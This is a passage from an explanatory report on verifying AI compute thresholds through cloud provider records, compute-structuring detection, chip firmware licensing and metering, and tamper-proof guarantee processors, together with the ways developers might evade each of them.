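Both programs can also refuse work. Slurm's administrators can cap the total GPU-minutes an account uses, and Kubernetes can limit how many GPUs a team holds at once. Organisations use these limits to share expensive machines fairly, but a regulator's cap on chip-hours would work the same way.

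A rented cluster may have two schedulers. A tenant often installs its own copy of Slurm or Kubernetes on the machines it rents, and it can edit that copy's records. The provider's management software, which assigned the machines to the tenant, has separate records. They would show, for example, that the tenant had 10,000 chips for 26 days, but not how it divided them among jobs.

Published proposals rely mainly on the provider's records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses billing data and measurements that providers already collect. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) comes closer to a check in the scheduler itself. Its method examines submitted jobs as well as running ones, so a provider could apply it before a job starts. The paper describes the method's steps but doesn't include a working scheduler.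 Dean and Larsen's proposed log of every workload would also fit naturally into a company's scheduler.

### Four roles for the provider

Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to do something similar for the few customers that train or run very large models. They describe four roles for providers.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the developer's model and data from theft. Good providers can already stop opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. As a *record keeper*, the provider records who used how much compute and normally releases this information only when the law requires it. As a *verifier*, it compares a customer's claims with what the provider's machines did, either continuously or in spot checks. As an *enforcer*, it can slow or stop a customer's work, or withhold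 chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run.

Record keeping and cutting off accounts are the most practical of these functions because providers already do both. Heim and colleagues based their assessment partly on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies. They also assessed how easily a customer could falsify each kind of information.

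| Information | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip utilisation and memory traffic | Some do | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
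| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

A cloud provider can't confirm which data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a safety evaluation, without access to code and data that it normally promises not to inspect. Confidential computing would also hide some of the utilisation readings, but the provider would still know the chip-hours from the bill. Even when a customer controls all the software on its rented machines, the provider still controls the network.

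### From chip-hours to a limit on FLOP

Heim and colleagues estimate a customer's compute as

number of chips × time × peak rate × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. Billing records supply the chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak rate. The provider has to assume or measure the utilisation. Setting it to 100% gives a ceiling. For the example run's 6.25 million chip-hours on H100s, that ceiling is

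6.25 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 10^15 FLOP per second = 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ceiling is 2.5 times the true figure. The ceiling doubles to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips might have used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

Such a loose ceiling can still rule customers out. The provider can establish, without looking inside the job, that the example run didn't reach the 10^26 operations in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. The provider can't rule out the EU's 10^25 in the same way, because the customer would need to have used less than about 1.4 million H100-hours. Billing records can therefore reduce a long list of customers to a short one, but the provider needs better measurements for those that remain.

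Assuming a more realistic utilisation doesn't settle the question either, because the example run can fall above or below the EU threshold depending on which ordinary rate is assumed. The provider could instead use readings from the chips' counters, memory traffic or power supply, which some providers already collect for maintenance.

Even an exact total would cover all of a customer's computing, not just the work on a particular model. The same 6.25 million chip-hours could have gone into one large run, several small ones or a service for the public. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare how they divided their compute and comparing the declaration with the traffic between machines. Machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job.

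### Checking who the customer is

A provider can add up a customer's chip-hours only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. Know-your-customer checks, a term from banking, are meant to establish this. Ansari describes them as covering a company's ultimate owners, key personnel and the stated purpose of the work. Heim and colleagues also suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on them. This seems reasonable for the few customers that want 10,000 GPUs, though it would be excessive for a student renting one.

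Once the provider knows who the customer is, the monitoring can be simple. Ansari cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. The providers wouldn't need access to the customer's data or code.

A determined customer could still use a shell company or false documents to hide their identity. Heim and colleagues warn that AI may make forgeries more convincing, and note that websites were already advertising AI-generated photos of fake identity cards in 2024. A thorough check at one cloud provider also helps little if the customer can go to another with weaker checks.

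### Splitting a run to stay under a threshold

Suppose the example developer finishes its run, moves the model to a second provider and trains it there for another 26 days. Training has now used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold, but each provider has recorded only 9 × 10^24. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transfer to avoid a reporting limit.

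Heim and colleagues expected structuring to be difficult at the frontier. If a threshold is slightly above existing models and the next generation needs about ten times as much compute, a developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers. Anthropic's recent models below 10^26 operations weaken this argument because they suggest that a developer may not need to exceed a threshold tenfold to gain something, and two providers are enough for a model just over the threshold.

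Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could detect structuring under five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and similar measurements.
3. Providers verify their customers' identities.
4. Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

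Providers already meet much of the second assumption. The fourth is the furthest from current practice, and Seferis and Fist see it mainly as a political problem, because governments would have to agree on who receives the reports. Providers could protect some privacy by replacing customers' names with identifiers, as long as every provider used the same identifier for the same customer. The fifth assumption also defines success as forcing anyone who evades detection to spend three years or more on training, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

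The method first sorts individual jobs by total compute, rate of compute and bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if the customer says it is or if it exceeds the limits on all three measures. If it exceeds one or two, it counts as potentially training. The limit on total compute is far below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that it also catches jobs that are pieces of a larger run.

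The method then combines a customer's jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined compute or rate is too high, the customer is due for inspection. In the example, a regulator with both providers' reports would add the two halves and find the full 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Seferis and Fist argue for the method but haven't tested it on real or simulated jobs, so it has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. Their reasoning is convincing for pieces that run in sequence, because dividing a run doesn't change its total compute or its rate. They also argue that disguising a job can only add activity, so its compute, rate and bandwidth can't fall below the limits. That holds for chips and hours, which the provider allocates, but is less certain for bandwidth, which depends partly on the training method.

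Rahman and Tajdari object that this defence relies on every provider correctly classifying the work on its own GPUs, and that it fails if tenants can disguise training. Seferis and Fist reduce the problem by flagging jobs very readily, but the work then has to be classified correctly during inspections. At the example's rate, about 260 chips running for three years would reach 10^25 FLOP. A limit on the rate strict enough to prevent this would flag every customer with more chips than that, including companies that only run finished models.

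Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training. Their reasoning is more plausible for a threshold of 10^26, where the equivalent figure is 2,600 chips. With the lower threshold, regulators would need a quick way, such as the classifiers based on GPU readings described earlier, to clear the many customers that weren't training. But a training run disguised well enough to fool the classifier would also be cleared.

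Pieces of a training run are harder to connect when they run in parallel. Normally, all the chips exchange updates at every step, which requires links that separate data centres rarely have. Newer methods exchange updates much less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced this communication about 500-fold, though only with models of up to 1 billion parameters and four servers of eight GPUs each. They argue that the remaining traffic would still be easy to notice at frontier scale. The example model's weights take up 200 GB, so one exchange every 500 steps would move roughly 200 GB every 20 minutes. A provider's meters would easily register that, but a large customer might also move that much data for ordinary reasons.

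*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a less optimistic assessment. The machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that such methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, that detecting it will be challenging unless providers share information, and that it is unclear how often anyone will try it. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the pieces can train almost independently, for example if a developer could train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but Seferis and Fist know of no test on frontier models.

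Some of those pieces might not be at a large provider. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a dangerous model trained across many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Its suggestions include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, and asking internet service providers to look for suspicious transfers. Lowering the size limit would bring more small operators under surveillance, making the scheme more intrusive and expensive.

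### What the law requires of providers

The United States has come close to requiring customer checks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have imposed know-your-customer, monitoring and reporting duties on US cloud providers and their foreign resellers. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule implemented a 2021 order on cyberattacks and parts of the now-rescinded Executive Order 14110. According to National Law Review, providers would have had to report foreign customers they knew were training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting duty didn't cover domestic customers.

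*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The entry draws on a March 2025 copy of the rule. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). The bill's sponsors would have had less reason to propose a voluntary channel if providers already had a general duty to report.

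In November 2026, BIS extended export controls with an interim final rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

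This licence requirement gives data centres a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. But it depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of compute, not on whether the customer is training a model. A US developer that used more than 10^26 operations on a rented cluster wouldn't trigger it.

The EU's AI Act places its duties for large models on the developer, which reports its own compute. Heim and colleagues note that EU environmental rules already require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s, to report their energy use and data traffic. Those figures cover the whole site, so they don't identify which customer trained a model there.

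### Tenants and owners

A tenant starts with an ordinary customer account and no access to the provider's records. To make those records misleading, it would have to deceive the provider about its identity or the purpose of its work, or split the work among providers that don't share information. This takes money and organisation more than technical skill. Changing the number of chip-hours on the bill would require a breach of the provider's systems or help from one of its employees. For domestic regulation of rented compute, these records are therefore a fairly strong check on how much compute a customer used, but a much weaker one on what the customer used it for.

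A laboratory that owns its cluster keeps the records of its own computing. Its administrators could use their everyday access to change an entry or give a training job an innocent label. A milder form of this problem can arise when a cloud provider has financial ties to its customer. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose treating a company's internal use like a customer's, so that owning a data centre would not exempt the company from reporting. This would close a legal gap, but the company would still be reporting on its own use.

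An outside auditor could compare a laboratory's records with evidence that other companies hold. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks, direct inspections, whistleblower protection and a registry of chip sales. If a laboratory bought 10,000 chips but its scheduler lists only 8,000, the laboratory would have to explain where the other 2,000 are.

Auditors can also check spending records. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that cost figures can be used to detect errors or fraud in compute figures, and vice versa. A developer that buys answers from another company's model to use as training data may not know how much compute they took, but an auditor can check what the developer paid. In other cases cost is a poor substitute for compute, since data written by people can be expensive and take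 no compute.

The auditor's main difficulty is assigning hours to particular models. The developer that trained on 17 trillion tokens while declaring 15 trillion used about 850,000 more chip-hours than the declared run needed. If it deleted those hours from the scheduler's records, an auditor might notice that 10,000 chips had apparently been idle for three and a half days. If it instead relabelled them as inference, the totals would still match the purchases and the electricity bills. The auditor would then have to examine the jobs themselves, for example by choosing some at random and asking the developer to show what they computed.

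## Checks in chip firmware

A laboratory that owns its cluster can relabel a job in the scheduler, but it normally can't rewrite the firmware on its chips. A check in firmware could therefore be effective against the cluster's operator, whereas most checks higher in the stack are effective only against customers who rent the cluster. Researchers have proposed firmware that logs fingerprints of a model's weights, certifies every workload, or stops a chip that has no valid licence. All of these proposals need the chip maker's help.

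### Where firmware runs and who can change it

An AI chip contains small general-purpose processors alongside the circuits that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each GPU, according to Petrie and Aarne. Some form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and can access everything on the GPU, including its memory. Firmware on that processor could read a model's weights directly instead of relying on the framework or the driver to report them. Other components, such as the network card, have their own firmware and often come from other manufacturers, so some checks might not need the GPU maker's help.

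An operator can install a modified driver, but secure boot blocks modified firmware. A signature check alone would still accept an old release that predates the regulator's check. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) points out that NVIDIA's documentation lists both features for the H100.

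As a result, a regulator that wanted a new check would have to persuade or compel the manufacturer to write and sign it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer might be able to take over firmware approval by revoking the manufacturer's keys.

If the manufacturer signs a flawed release, any chip whose minimum version number still allows that release could keep using it indefinitely. NVIDIA made this kind of mistake when it accidentally released a driver without the mining limit. Petrie therefore wants each chip to attest that its minimum version number has gone up, as well as that it is currently running the latest firmware.

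### Logging fingerprints of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes combining firmware, physical inspections and records kept by the owner to detect large training runs that broke a rule, even if the runs have already ended.

During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, which change at every step. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy those weights to the owner's storage and record a hash of the copy. The hash would stay in memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip would sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The verifier would hold a commitment to the weights but not the weights themselves.

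The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run and provide the matching one for each hash. The two sides would then check, on a cluster they both trust, that the transcript leads to the hashed weights. A genuine transcript contains the total compute, the data and the training method, so the same system could support many rules. Shavit later worked with Choi and Duvenaud on the transcript tests described earlier. The weaknesses of those tests, including in handling reinforcement learning and detecting small amounts of undeclared data, would also affect this design.

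Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or the owner would send the chips to a neutral site. For each chip, an inspector would check the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The sample can be fairly small because the verifier needs to find only one chip from the forbidden run. Suppose an owner has 1 million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a run like the example. The chance that 300 random inspections miss them all is

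0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

This assumes every chip in the run has logged a hash. Shavit suggests an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, only about 93% of the chips would log at least one hash in 26 days, which raises the chance of missing the run from 5% to about 6%.

Using fewer chips for longer would help the owner very little. A run on 1,000 chips would take almost nine months, and 300 inspections a month over that period would have about a 7% chance of missing all of those chips, ignoring missing snapshots.

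A compute cap is harder to check than a ban on certain data, because a snapshot is evidence of a violation only if the chip took it after the run passed the cap. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching runs that reach at least twice the cap. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier could expect to catch a run of 2 × 10^25 but might well miss one of 1.1 × 10^25. To catch these smaller violations, the verifier could look for runs above half the cap, but this would take more inspections.

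Shavit estimates that catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, with 90% probability, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That seems manageable, but the number of inspections is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would require more than 2 million a year.

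The snapshots would also interrupt training. On the example's 10,000 chips, one chip would freeze every 86 seconds on average, and the others might have to wait for it. If each pause lasted a second, the run would slow down by about 1.2%. The actual slowdown depends on how quickly the firmware can copy and hash the weights, which Shavit did not test.

Finding the weights looks harder, because training programs store them in different parts of memory. The owner could declare where they are, and the firmware could log the compiled program so that an inspector can check the declaration later. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could approve each program before it runs, much as Apple approves iPhone apps.

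The other problem is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to tell these apart from training. Shavit accepts that some chips will have to be exempt until someone solves this. The verifier could then conclude only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the owner allowed it to monitor, which leaves a serious gap if the owner has thousands of exempt chips.

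### Certifying every workload

Baker and colleagues sketch a system in which developers loading a workload declare whether it is training or inference and where the model and data will be in memory. The system software, which consists of the firmware and an approved operating system, checks the declaration against the code and data. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their updates to the weights, so an array declared as weights should show that pattern. The software then signs a certificate identifying the code and data that produced the result.

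The software could also check that the model meets the rule, for instance by running an agreed safety evaluation. A verifier that wants to keep its test questions secret could run them using confidential computing. Alternatively, the software could sign a log that the verifier tests later on a trusted cluster.

AICert and the other signed training records described earlier cover only the runs a developer chooses to use them for. Under Baker and colleagues' system, the chips would certify everything they run. The owner might still withhold a certificate, so each chip would keep a count of the certificates it has issued in secure storage. A verifier could compare that count with the number of certificates received to see whether any are missing.

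Certificates could also state how many chip-hours each workload used. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificate for the example run covers 6.25 million, the owner has to account for the other 950,000. This check works best for a cluster that is nearly always busy, because otherwise the owner can claim the chips were idle.

The system also depends on the chip running the approved firmware all the time. Otherwise, an owner could run it on the day of an inspection and something else the week before. Many chips let their owners turn secure boot off, so Baker and colleagues suggest an irreversible counter that counts every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The counter would have to be large, because at 2 billion cycles per second a 32-bit counter returns to zero after about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter lasts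 nearly 300 years.

If the counter had gone up since the last inspection, the verifier would know how long the chip had run unapproved firmware, but not what the chip had computed in that time. The counter has to be a physical circuit because the approved firmware can't record anything while it isn't running. A firmware update therefore couldn't add a counter to chips already in data centres.

Clusters may also mix chips that run the approved software with chips that don't. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip check its neighbours' certificates before working with them. Even with this check, the problem of recognising disguised models and data remains unsolved.

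### Chips that need a licence

Under offline licensing, a chip needs regular permission from a regulator to keep operating. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US security think tank CNAS, proposed such licences, and the research organisation RAND analysed a similar scheme the same month. Petrie then worked out a simple version that needs only a firmware update.

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small signed file that contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a new licence and takes these steps:

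1. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip.
2. It confirms that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
3. It permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It lets the chip work while the meter counts down, and stops the chip when the meter reaches zero.

The chip's owner can request licences by email and load the files by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. A stolen chip stops when its licence runs out, so the regulator doesn't have to send a signal to switch it off.

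Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is about 5.8 days at 2 billion cycles per second. The example run would need five such licences for each chip, or 50,000 in total. A computer could issue these automatically, but a chip might run out of the memory that permanently records used licences. Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this kind. If each licence took one bit, 100 bits would last 19 months. Longer licences would solve this, but would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

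The allowance could be a number of operations or memory transfers, and an unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Ansari reports that in RAND's version, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the example would do the work of 100 licensed chips.

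Most of these proposals mainly address smuggling and theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends regular authorisation from the compute provider, describes firmware measures as an imperfect way to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. A developer training a model in its own data centre is a different problem, because the regulator knows who it is and would normally give it licences.

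### Making the licence depend on evidence

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's licence only after auditors receive evidence that the chip's recent work complied with the rules. Auditors would apply the rules by examining training records or workload certificates, so the firmware would only have to check the signature on the licence.

For the example run, a batch of 5.8-day licences, one for each of the 10,000 chips, would cover about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Before issuing the next batch, the regulator would ask for signed records of the training so far. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, it could issue five batches and refuse the sixth.

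This would make a missing training record hard to overlook, because a developer that submitted nothing would soon have no working chips. But the evidence would still have to be reliable. A developer could ask for licences to run a chatbot and then use the chips for training, and the firmware in Petrie's design would not detect the difference.

Clock cycles are also an imprecise measure of compute. If a more efficient program delivered 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each chip instead of 4 × 10^14, the same five batches would allow 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would therefore need evidence of the program's efficiency as well as its purpose.

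Developers could save up licences to keep working after the regulator refuses new ones. To limit this, Petrie proposes that chips attest to having used their old licences before the regulator issues more. The regulator would also have to issue licences promptly, since a late one could stop an entire lawful training run. Letting each chip store several licences would reduce that risk but delay the effect of a refusal.

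Rival states might not want a foreign authority to be able to stop their chips. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the developer's own designated chips grant the licences and the verifier only monitors the requests. The verifier would learn which chips were in use but couldn't shut them down.

### Counting operations on the chip

RAND's report also proposed adapting the performance counters already on the H100. According to Ansari, extra logic on the chip would cap a counter at a maximum set by the licence. Counting FLOP instead of clock cycles would remove the uncertainty about efficiency. An allowance of 10^21 FLOP for each of the example's 10,000 chips would limit them to 10^25 FLOP in total, however well the program was tuned.

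Using a chip's existing performance counters is the cheapest of the three approaches to on-chip metering that Ansari compares, because it builds on circuits already there. Ansari also considers it the weakest against a determined adversary, since the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Programmers want to choose what a counter measures and reset it at will, but a regulator needs a counter that the owner can't change. NVIDIA would also have to revise its full confidential mode, which switches the performance counters off.

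Petrie repeats the RAND report's suggestion to compare several meters and cancel the chip's remaining allowance if their readings don't match. That would make tampering harder, but a faulty meter could stop an honest developer's chip.

Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and separate protected processors for international agreements. This seems sensible because even an imperfect counter can expose mistakes in the total a developer reports. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes starting similarly, with the power, clock and temperature readings that chips already provide. Publicly funded clusters would build a shared observatory for this data while researchers worked on measurements that are harder to forge.

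### What firmware can't establish alone

Firmware could give a reliable count of operations, but the same count could come from training, inference or a climate model. Firmware could also copy the training data from the chip's memory, where text is stored as numbers that stand for tokens. Those numbers contain no record of where the text came from or whether the developer had permission to use it. Each proposal therefore depends on information from outside the firmware.

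| Proposal | What the verifier would have after the example run | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | About 26,000 hashes | The developer's training transcript |
| Workload certificates | Signed records of the code, data and model | A way to recognise disguised models and data |
| Clock-cycle licences | A record of 50,000 licences issued | The chips' efficiency and the purpose of the work |
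| FLOP counters | A reading of 9 × 10^20 FLOP on each chip | A list of the chips that trained the same model |

The last row matters because thresholds apply to models rather than individual chips. If a developer used 20,000 chips to train one model and each stayed within an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, the total could reach 2 × 10^25. The regulator would have to combine the counter readings with the scheduler's records or other evidence of which chips worked together.

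### Physical access and progress so far

If secure boot is permanently on and has no flaws, an operator can't replace the firmware using administrator rights alone. But researchers have documented physical attacks that defeat the start-up checks on some devices. These attacks require specialised equipment and direct access to the hardware, and an operator has that access.

Petrie expects such attacks will be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. Shavit adds that most of them damage a chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. These arguments are fairly convincing when the attacker is a company, which would risk a heavy penalty to gain a small number of unlocked chips. But a state may have better laboratories and may be able to compel a domestic chip maker to sign firmware without the check.

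In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for offline licensing would take about three months and a more robust version six months. Petrie also estimated that deployment could follow within a year. No chip maker appears to have released such firmware for AI chips since. Two years later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development, citing an assessment that found no working prototypes.

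The closest commercial precedent is probably Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to activate extra features on server processors. Intel's documentation describes signed certificates for the processor's licence state and its usage meter, so a commercial chip has already combined licensing and metering. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and is ending the programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The product was a much easier case, because a customer who defeated it would have gained only extra processor features.

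Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), puts the checks in the chip's circuits instead of its firmware. It spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across each chip, so that there is no single check to defeat. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work. Someone without a licence would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts they control. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

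CNAS envisages a gradual transition of this kind, starting with licensing firmware on exported chips and moving to tamper-evident and then tamper-proof hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in safeguards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

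## Measurements taken outside the software

A check in firmware needs the chip maker's help, and a rival government may not trust the chip maker. Checks higher in the stack have a more basic weakness when the prover owns the cluster, because the prover can alter whatever its software reports. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that security has to extend down to the hardware, because otherwise there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring.

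Some researchers therefore want the verifier to take its own measurements, with equipment that the operator doesn't control. Three separate proposals are to seal an extra processor in with each AI chip, to record the traffic entering and leaving the data centre, and to measure the electric current that a chip draws. All three require somebody to install and protect equipment inside the operator's building, so they are harder to introduce than a software update.

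### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. An auditable "guarantee processor" would check declared computations and sign receipts for training runs. A secure enclosure around this processor and the AI chip would protect both from physical tampering.

Outsiders can't realistically audit a modern GPU because it is too complicated and contains too many trade secrets. A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler, and its designers could publish everything about it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result when they disagree. The processor would still need a fair amount of computing power. Rechecking the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell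 GPU would take about 0.5% of that GPU's capacity.

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and wipes the secret keys if anyone breaks in. It can also permanently disable the AI chip. Enforcing a rule about future work requires disabling the chip, because an operator that no longer cares about detection could otherwise break the seal and continue training.

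Companies have protected small security processors this way for decades, but AI chips are harder to enclose. Each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the sealed enclosure. Chips also fail. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have one about every 29 days. Not every interruption calls for a repair, but an enclosure that nobody may open would need spare chips inside. Sealing each chip separately avoids the need for these spares but takes more design work for each type of chip.

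### Putting the processor on the data path

A guarantee processor that only sits beside the AI chip depends on other components for its information. Petrie and Aarne prefer to place it on the chip's data path, where all data and instructions pass through it or a buffer it can read. They call this arrangement an interlock. It lets the processor treat the chip as a black box, which reduces how much the chip's maker has to disclose.

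The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and gives the decryption keys only to approved chips. A chip without a key can't take part, so this produces a reliable list of the chips working together.

An interlock closer to the chip has to handle more data. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power respectively, or dedicated circuits of similar size.

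The cheapest of these places to measure from is the network card, which already links each server to the rest of the cluster. Recent cards handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can read a GPU's memory directly. A data centre can also get them from a company other than the GPU maker. Amazon, for example, fits its own cards to NVIDIA racks. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify.

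However, the GPUs inside one server exchange most of their data over faster links that bypass the card. In the example run, even if 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each had modified cards, the verifier would still need memory readings to learn about the work inside each one. Those readings pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify them. The large cloud companies have also built their own network hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

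### Counting FLOP across many chips

A FLOP counter on a single chip can't establish which other chips worked on the same model. The interlock can, because the chips have to exchange data through it. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure:

1. The operator restarts every chip, which clears its memory.
2. Each interlock gives its chip a new session number and sets the chip's FLOP count to zero.
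3. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log listing every chip that could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any unfamiliar chips to its own log. For a chip already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back.

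| Event | With a single running total | With a log of separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B uses A's result and finishes | 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | 5,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The running total includes A's work twice. The log gives the correct answer of 3,000, because A's entry comes back unchanged. In general,

total FLOP = sum, over all chips in the log, of the highest count received for that chip.

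For the example run, the log would have 10,000 entries of 9 × 10^20 FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10^24. At 28 bytes per entry, it would take up about 280 kilobytes, which is negligible next to the gigabytes that the chips exchange. If a developer used 20,000 chips and kept each one just below 10^21 FLOP, the finished model's log would list all 20,000, and anyone reading it could see that the total was nearly 2 × 10^25.

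The method counts work that could have contributed to a model, which may be more than the work that did. A chip that spent a week on something else and then sent one message to the training run would add its whole week to the total. Developers could avoid this by restarting chips between jobs. Petrie and Aarne also mention that the method could miss work whose results never leave the chip, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem.

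Data from outside the monitored cluster is a bigger problem because it arrives without a log. A file described as training text might contain the output of earlier, uncounted computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock hash all such data and accept it only once an auditor has confirmed where it came from, or after a delay long enough to make it of little use to an evader. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs. But an honest developer would also have to wait, or pay for an audit, before training on last week's customer conversations.

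The calculation also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether that count would come from the chip's performance counters, its kernels or its power use. The first two depend partly on the chip maker, which weakens the claim that nothing inside the chip has to be trusted for the interlock to work.

### Years to deploy, and the prototypes so far

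Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in 3.7 to 7.9 years. They guess that manufacturers would first need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on how quickly the stock of NVIDIA computing power has grown. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the replacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the current round of data centre construction, but integrated hardware would have missed that date even if work had begun when they wrote.

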